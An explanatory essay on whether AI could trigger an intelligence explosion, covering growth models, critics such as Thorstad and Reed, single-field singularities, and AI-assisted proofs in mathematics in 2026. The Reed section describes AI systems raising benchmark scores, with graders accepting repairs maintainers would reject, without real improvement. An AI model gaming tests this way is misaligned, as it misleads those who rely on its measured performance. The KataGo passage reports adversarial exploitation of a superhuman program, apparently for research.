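### A model of research that speeds itself up

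The model describes progress in software, because developers can improve software without building new factories. It is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software and *R* is research effort. The number β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

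Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which is R^λ/A^β. With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* increases, so a company must keep hiring to maintain its pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), and the outcome depends on the ratio λ/β:

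- If the ratio is above 1, growth speeds up and leads to a finite-time blow-up.
- If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If it is below 1, growth continues but slows down.

Small differences in the ratio have large effects. Let β be 1 and let the first doubling of software quality take one year. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and *A* becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. Real software would reach some physical limit before becoming infinitely good, but it might improve a great deal first.

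#### The estimates from Forethought

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the ratio from past progress in software. They concluded that if AI automated AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In the model, this means the ratio could be above 1, but their estimates do not establish that it is.

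A second paper from August 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adds a more detailed model of how much progress would speed up at first and how far software could improve before it reached its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the second paper is not independent evidence that the ratio is above 1.

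*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises this whole approach, arguing that the data are weak and the models misspecified. It describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes running targeted experiments. One reader of the post suggests instead studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as AI models' need for large amounts of data and their inability to learn continuously.

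#### Limited computing power

Besides thinking, AI researchers train models to test their ideas, and these experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips could spend most of their time waiting. If experiments take up half the time a project needs, even infinitely fast thinking would only make the project twice as fast.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each doubling of software quality, experiments will speed up along with the rest of the research, and progress could keep accelerating.

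That reply depends on whether small experiments are good enough. A method that works in a small model does not always work in a large one, and developers who want to test large models will keep using up whatever computing power they have. Better software reduces the computing power a given experiment needs, but if each new generation of models needs larger experiments, the amount needed for the important ones may not fall.

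#### Feedback from the outside world

AI researchers might also run out of good ways to tell whether a model has improved. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues that AI systems isolated in a data centre would improve their test scores without becoming much better at tasks such as running a large company. The data they need often does not exist until someone tries the task, because the result depends on how customers, voters or competitors react.

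Reed gives the example of a popular programming test in which models repair real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted. A model could therefore raise its score without producing more usable repairs.

The argument is weakest where a computer can fully check the result, as in arithmetic or formal proof. AI's rapid progress in mathematics fits this pattern. AI research is only partly checkable, since a computer can measure how fast a program runs more easily than whether a model gives good advice. Reed accepts that automated research could produce rapid gains in some fields, and doubts only that a superintelligence good at everything would soon follow.

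### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that supporters of the idea have not justified the enormous growth it requires, though he does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. His objections rest partly on bottlenecks and partly on evidence about how research, hardware and intelligence have grown.

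#### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones are harder. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing their spending. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also face this difficulty, since it comes from the problems and not from the people who work on them.

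However, the chip figures weaken the case for self-improvement less than they seem to. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while the research effort needed to maintain that pace grew about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, so the ratio λ/β for chips was about 5, still far above 1 even though ideas became harder to find.

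There was no explosion because research effort depended on people and money, so it rose only 18-fold while transistor counts rose about three million-fold. If better chips had automatically produced better chip researchers, the model would predict accelerating growth. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion if machines can do the research.

#### Growth that doesn't last

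Thorstad has a stronger argument about how long rapid growth would have to continue. Supporters of the singularity often imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, so growth would have to stay rapid through many doublings. Other quantities have failed to keep up such growth. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

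Physical limits could slow AI in a similar way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and densely packed circuits overheat. But according to Nordhaus, the power a computer needs for a given speed fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC and the desktop computers of the 2010s. Limits that look close may therefore leave a lot of room for improvement, although these gains may not continue.

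#### More computing without much more intelligence

The objection most relevant to calculation is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over the same period. He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

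Part of that contrast comes from the scales. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. Steady gains in rating therefore mean that the odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. But this growth doesn't show that faster calculation automatically produces intelligence, because a chess program with an enormous rating still can't design a chip.

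#### Chalmers and Bostrom

David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the possibility of a singularity, assumes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he points out that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable.

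Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that general intelligence shouldn't be confused with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Similarly, calculators are far better at arithmetic than Turing was, but they can't design anything.

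Nick Bostrom argues that the speed at which machine intelligence improves equals the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Such growth requires effort to rise while difficulty stays low.

One of Bostrom's reasons for low difficulty concerns memory. Developers could improve a system that had learned from a small database by training it on something as large as the Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees this would help but doubts it would keep helping for long. Developers have since trained models on trillions of tokens of text, so much of that improvement has already happened. It made the models far more knowledgeable but did not by itself set off an intelligence explosion.

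### Faster thought and greater intelligence

One version of the loop depends only on speed. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, presents it as the most compelling argument for a singularity and traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems match the researchers, they also take two years to double computer speed, and then they run twice as fast. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the whole series is over in four years.

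The self-improvement argument applies only to an AI that can already do a researcher's job. Doubling the speed of such a system doubles the research it does, but doubling the speed of a calculator only produces more sums. Computers became billions of times faster after ENIAC, but speed alone didn't make them able to do a researcher's job.

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, even when the researchers are AIs. If the computer running a simulated world full of people became a thousand times faster, and everything in that world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing and make the same decisions as before. Observers outside would see events pass too quickly to follow, but the inhabitants would not have become more intelligent.

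The result is different if only one inhabitant speeds up. That person has more time to think between events and can probably make better decisions. But information still arrives at the old rate, and there may be a limit to what anyone can conclude from a small amount of it. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for experiments, so the benefit of its extra calculation depends on how much more it can learn from each result by thinking longer.

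Some tasks also have a best possible performance. In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses can't get better, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer could search every possible game, so programs can only get closer to it. Hutter measures intelligence mathematically, as a system's average success across all possible environments. Scores run from 0 to 1, so infinite intelligence is impossible on that scale.

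A limit on intelligence does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because people could be far below it. Hutter thinks they probably are, but can't rule out that they are already close. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Noah Smith, suspects that they are fairly close. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly round. He lists faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall as advantages machines have apart from intelligence, but says people can already get most of these from tools.

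On Noahpinion, Smith argues that these advantages could transform the economy even if Chollet is right. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, which it can't do with its best engineer. A system with an enormous working memory might also record thousands of small tricks that factory workers use without noticing, and find better combinations of them. Machines with roughly human intelligence but superhuman memory and speed would then greatly raise productivity, even without Good's loop.

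### How much AI research AI now does

AI's role in its own development is hard to measure because companies publish little about it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that around the end of 2025, models could write and revise software for an hour or more without help, and Google DeepMind's AlphaDev had found faster ways to sort data, which programmers had adopted. But people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that AI was improving "bits of the next AI".

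A year later, in the lecture where he declared the singularity under way, Clark reported that Anthropic's code output had risen almost tenfold. This is one of the most direct recent measurements of AI's effect on AI research. But writing code is only one step towards a better model, so ten times as much code does not mean that models improve ten times as fast.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of the difference. If writing code took up 30% of the work and became ten times faster, research as a whole would be 1.37 times as fast. If it took up half, research would be 1.8 times as fast, and if it took up 90%, 5.3 times. Anthropic has not published the share. The estimate assumes that researchers write the same code in less time, but some of the increase may be code they would not have bothered to write before. It is also unclear from Clark's wording whether the figure is for each researcher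 or for the whole company. If it is for the whole company, some of the growth could come from hiring.

When AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck can also move to later stages, such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten ideas a month and test five, and with AI it comes up with thirty and tests six. It has three times as many ideas, but it learns only 20% more about which ones work.

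Such delays may matter less in AI research than in some other sciences, because software can run many AI experiments automatically, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Clark expects AI to speed up experiments in other sciences too, as it learns to operate laboratory equipment.

If progress were getting faster, improvements of equal size would come closer together. AI has improved quickly. The best net score on the AA-Omniscience test rose steeply within a year, but companies also bought more chips and hired more people in that time. To find out how much of the improvement came from AI's own research, a company could give similar projects the same number of chips, let only some of the teams use AI, and compare how long each team took to reach the same result.

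## Whether one field can have a singularity of its own

Some writers think a field has its own singularity as soon as machines surpass people in it, even if those machines can't design their own successors. By that definition, arithmetic would have had its singularity in the 1940s and chess in 1997. Damien Scott's interview contained an early form of the idea, and others have since defended it at more length.

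### A frontier that machines cross one field at a time

*The Singularity Is Not an Event*, by Jonathan Robinson, directly defends the idea that one field can have its own singularity. Robinson writes for CloudResearch, a company that recruits people for online studies. He describes a "rolling frontier" that machines have already crossed in chess, Go, certain kinds of medical imaging and protein folding. Each time, he argues, experts had insisted that the field needed intuition or judgement that no machine could have. When a machine succeeded, people decided that the field had been a special case and kept waiting for the real singularity.

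Robinson's main example is survey-taking, a frontier that machines have not yet crossed. A detection system scores each respondent, with people scoring near 0 and bots near 1. The two groups are 0.54 apart, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them without errors. Robinson expects the gap to close as bots learn to imitate how people type and move a mouse, and he would count that as a singularity in survey-taking. But a bot could close the gap by imitating an ordinary person, without surpassing anyone, so a singularity in this sense can be quite a small event.

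Robinson allows for exceptions. In a study with more than 6,200 participants, people rated the same supportive message as more caring when they believed a person had written it. He concludes that better technology may never be enough in such cases, because people value that another person chose to help.

Noah Smith goes further, arguing in an essay republished by Asia Times that language models are already superintelligent. He writes that once computers far outdid people at calculation and memorisation, people stopped counting those abilities as intelligence and used the word for what machines still could not do, such as reasoning, recognising patterns and holding a conversation. Language models can now do most of those things roughly as well as people. They also have a computer's memory and speed, so they can do things no person can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes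 and extracting many of its conclusions, though Smith suspects they may never be much better than people at choosing a restaurant.

Smith's argument supports a singularity in memory or calculation less than it seems to. He says that computers in 2021 already had superhuman memory and speed but were not superintelligent, and that language models supplied the missing part, which he calls the "last mile". Memory and speed matter enormously in his argument, but only in combination with other abilities.

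Readers of Noahpinion, where the essay first appeared, objected to the word "superintelligence". One wrote that people do not normally use it for a "jagged" intelligence, which excels at some tasks but is well below human level at many common-sense ones. Another asked why a scientist who had spent months on a project with an AI was still working at all, if the AI was superintelligent. Smith's essay has a better answer to the first objection than to the second. He argues that people are jagged too, since his rabbit can tell sounds apart much better than he can, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack intelligence.

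Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, went further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), writing that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, for example, but no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Unlike Robinson, he means one singularity that has reached some fields before others. If the news of those weeks had arrived twenty years earlier, he would have taken it for the beginning of an AI singularity, so he thinks it would be dishonest to apply a stricter standard now.

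Aaronson's test measures how surprising an event is, which depends on what people expected beforehand. In 1946 some newspapers called ENIAC a "giant brain", and a reader from 1926 might well have found that news just as alarming, yet human affairs went on in recognisable form.

### Why arithmetic stopped counting as intelligence

Robinson and Aaronson both complain that people change the standard for intelligence once machines meet it. Sometimes people have a good reason to. Arithmetic was a useful sign of intelligence because it tends to go with other abilities in people. A clerk who could add quickly could probably also learn a new procedure or notice a suspicious bill. A calculator adds far faster than the clerk but can do neither. People changed how they used the word "intelligence" because they had learned that speed at addition is not a useful sign of it when the candidate may be a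 machine.

In chess, too, many people believed that a machine would have to think and plan as people do to play at champion level, until Deep Blue reached that level largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

The complaint is fairer when someone names a test in advance and then demands another after a machine passes it. But a machine can pass a fair test of intelligence without causing a singularity. Someone could agree with Smith that arithmetic belongs in the definition of intelligence and still ask what else changed when machines mastered it.

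### Objections from Seth, Kelly and Szabo

The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that a singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything". In his view, being very good at many things would not be enough, and people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight.

Requiring machines to be good at everything is probably too strict. People came to dominate the planet even though many animals hear better, and a machine that could not recommend a film might still transform an economy. Seth's other condition is harder to dismiss, because if machines surpass people in one field and life elsewhere goes on as before, there is no break with the past of the kind that von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil all had in mind.

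In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, written before modern language models, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, and a calculator is "a genius in math", but neither ranks above people because each is strong in only one dimension. Kelly says the same is true of physical strength. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

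Kelly and Robinson both start from the premise that intelligence has many dimensions, but they reach opposite conclusions. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Robinson reasons that without a single scale of intelligence, machines can never overtake people all at once, so singularities can only happen in separate fields. The two could agree on every fact about calculators and still disagree about the word "singularity."

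Kelly also makes the testable claim that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones, because engineers always face trade-offs. This is right for arithmetic, where a calculator needs a tiny fraction of the computation that a language model uses, but it looks wrong for research mathematics. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, is a general-purpose model that also drafts letters and writes software.

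The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected to the word "singularity" more than ten years ago, arguing that machines have been taking over human thinking in small pieces for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic first, and later machines took over logic, accounting and typesetting. Each had its own period of exponential or faster growth, but intelligence in general did not. Szabo expected every such curve to flatten as it approached physical limits. He saw nothing "singular" in a long series of such takeovers, and he did not think unpredictability made the idea clearer, since nobody can predict the stock market either.

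Szabo argues as an opponent but partly agrees with Robinson's history, and even grants that single fields can grow faster than exponentially. Supporters could reply that the fields may not stay separate. When machines took over arithmetic, the people who had done it could move to work that still needed a person, but they would not have that option if one system could do most of what people do at a computer. On unpredictability, supporters can answer that forecasters know at least the general range of tomorrow's weather and share prices, while Vinge doubted that anyone could know even that much about a world run by superhuman minds.

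### Four questions about each field

Everyone in this dispute accepts that machines have surpassed people in some fields, but that alone does not meet the definitions of a singularity. Good's requires progress that leads to further progress, Vinge's implies that people can no longer follow what happens, and von Neumann's requires a general change in human affairs. The table applies these requirements to four fields.

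| | Arithmetic | Chess | Go | Research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do machines beat every person? | yes | yes | yes, apart from one known trick | probably, at proving theorems that people have stated |
| Does progress feed on itself? | partly, through chip design | partly | yes, up to a limit | it has begun to |
| Can experts follow the results? | yes | mostly | mostly, after study | they can check them but not yet follow them |
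| Did the change spread beyond the field? | yes, very widely | hardly at all | the method spread, the skill did not | it has begun to |

#### Arithmetic

Machines have beaten every unaided person at arithmetic since the mid-1940s, and computers help to design faster computers, though people still do part of that work. The results are still easy to follow, since anyone can repeat a multiplication on paper. One shortcut for catching errors is to add up the digits of each number until a single digit is left. For 317 × 913 = 289,421, the numbers being multiplied give 2 and 4, and the answer gives 8, which is 2 × 4. An answer that fails this test must be wrong.

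Cheap calculation also spread into every science and nearly every business. This is the best evidence for calling its arrival a singularity, but Nordhaus found no lasting acceleration in economic growth.

#### Chess

Even in chess, a game with exact rules and scores, the crossing was gradual. Robinson dates it to 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the match was close. Kasparov won one of the six games and drew three. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat another champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by four points to two, and by then few people doubted that computers were ahead.

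Professional chess players now prepare their openings with computer analysis, and many have adopted plans they saw in the games of AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tested whether strong players could learn from AlphaZero directly. They searched its network for patterns that are rare in human games, then gave four grandmasters positions illustrating those patterns to study. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has learned.

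People may not be able to understand some of the chess that computers play. Programs have calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In one of these positions the win takes more than 500 moves, and strong players know the moves are right but can see no plan behind most of them.

Progress in computer chess is partly self-reinforcing, because developers train new programs on games that earlier programs played. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and the progress had little effect outside the game.

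#### Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is the clearest example of a machine that improves itself within one field. It started by playing random moves against itself. After each batch of games, the training software adjusted its neural network to predict the winners and the moves that a long search had selected. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training. Within three days, the program could win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee.

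That feedback loop ran without people in it, but it did not lead to an explosion. Improvement slowed as the program got stronger, and no program can do better than perfect play. The loop also changed only the network's parameters. People had designed the network and the training method, which the program could not redesign.

Human players improved too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play rose noticeably after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves tended to be better than earlier novelties, so players had done more than memorise the machine's openings.

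In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere, and KataGo did not react until too late. People had not found this weakness unaided. Pelrine learned to exploit it from the games of another program, which researchers had trained to search for it. A program can therefore be better than every person in normal play and still lose to an opponent who knows a particular weakness.

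AlphaGo's skill was useless outside Go, but DeepMind applied its method to chess and later to the search for faster ways to sort data. In that respect, work on Go changed more outside its own field than work on chess did.

### Research mathematics in late 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October it released a mass of results that mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force. Three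 days later Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). This question is related to P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that primes become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

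#### Whether machines now beat every mathematician

Hardly anyone expected these results so soon. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In July, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still in the 2040s, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Aaronson's conclusion that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems.

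People still contributed a good deal. The Navier–Stokes solutions grew out of an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says that he thought of combining two arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the matching setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. In a rival human effort, Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

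Cost also complicates the comparison. Aaronson estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution cost at least $15 million, enough to pay 150 mathematicians $100,000 each for a year. Mathematicians had already spent far more time than that on the problem without solving it, so the machine's lead is real, but the machine should be compared with a large group of mathematicians rather than with one.

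#### Who chose the problems

People chose all of these problems. Riemann posed his hypothesis, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put it and the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of Millennium Prize Problems. AI companies then decided which ones to attack, partly for commercial reasons. Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that the industry expects success in mathematics to persuade investors that it is on the path to superintelligence.

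The same is true of related work in physics. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, supplied a strategy for defining the standard theory of particles on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. A machine can therefore be superhuman at answering mathematical questions while people still decide which questions matter, and choosing them is a large part of a mathematician's skill.

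#### How long people need to absorb a proof

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of those checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

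Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take a person more than 20 years of full-time work. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version in ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So for a short time, mathematicians knew that their most famous conjecture was true but had almost no idea why.

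Mathematicians began to catch up quickly. Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which would take five or six weeks to read at ten seconds a line. The first readable explanations were starting to appear by 27 November. Williams expects mathematicians to spend several months extracting the ideas, compared with the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude took to find the proof.

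#### The medallists' standard

In September, before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed it. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If machines produce answers faster than people can do that work, the proxy stops being useful.

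Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, declined to sign, but one of his memories illustrates the value of working on a problem. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but along the way he discovered a rule that he would not have learned from being given a machine's proof of the theorem. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those differ by 6 each time. Taking repeated differences of fourth powers leads to a constant 24, and every other power leads to a constant in the same way.

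Other mathematicians find the declaration too simple. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, a basic family of algebraic objects, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding. But he notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, and he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what the profession chose to reward.

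Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that machines have met the medallists' standard. If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, then however certain the result was, the Riemann proof had achieved only part of that goal by late November.

#### Whether progress feeds on itself and spreads

Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann work runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about determinants, to 16 November. Within those six weeks, one company's AI-assisted result became a starting point for another's. Results accumulated faster, but the process did not yet run without people, who still carried the idea from one project to the next.

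Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. Williams thinks this is possible, but that the ability might also not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, the same models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. So far the ability has spread most clearly to theoretical physics, where Craig calls his result with GPT-6 Astra much more an answer in principle than in practice.

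### What "singularity" adds to "superhuman"

Robinson uses "singularity" for the point at which machines overtake people in a field. "Superhuman" already describes such machines, and it is the better word because it prompts the reader to ask at what task and under what conditions. The KataGo games show why those conditions matter. "Singularity" also suggests runaway growth, lost understanding and a changed world, which Robinson's examples mostly do not support.

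Using the phrase instead for a field that meets all four tests creates a different problem. If the change stays inside the field, as it did in chess, the rest of the world goes on as before and Seth's objection holds. If the change spreads widely, it is no longer a singularity of one field. These two cases are hard to separate in mathematics. It comes closest to passing all four tests, largely because the systems that prove the theorems are general and can also write code and help with physics.

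A narrower meaning would avoid both problems. A single-field singularity could be a period in which machines produce results in a field faster than its experts can absorb them. Superhuman performance alone would not qualify, since Go programs are superhuman and professionals have largely learned to follow their play. Mathematics may have entered such a period in the autumn of 2026, but it could leave it if people or machines learn to shorten and explain proofs quickly enough. Vinge and Kurzweil meant something much larger than a turning point that can reverse in a few months.

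Machines are superhuman at calculation and exact storage, but neither ability qualifies as a singularity, even in this weaker sense. Computers produce far more results than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read them all, because people know the method behind each one and can check any that matter. A disk drive holds far more than a person can remember, but it returns only what people or their programs put there, and making the drive faster or larger does not make its contents harder to understand.
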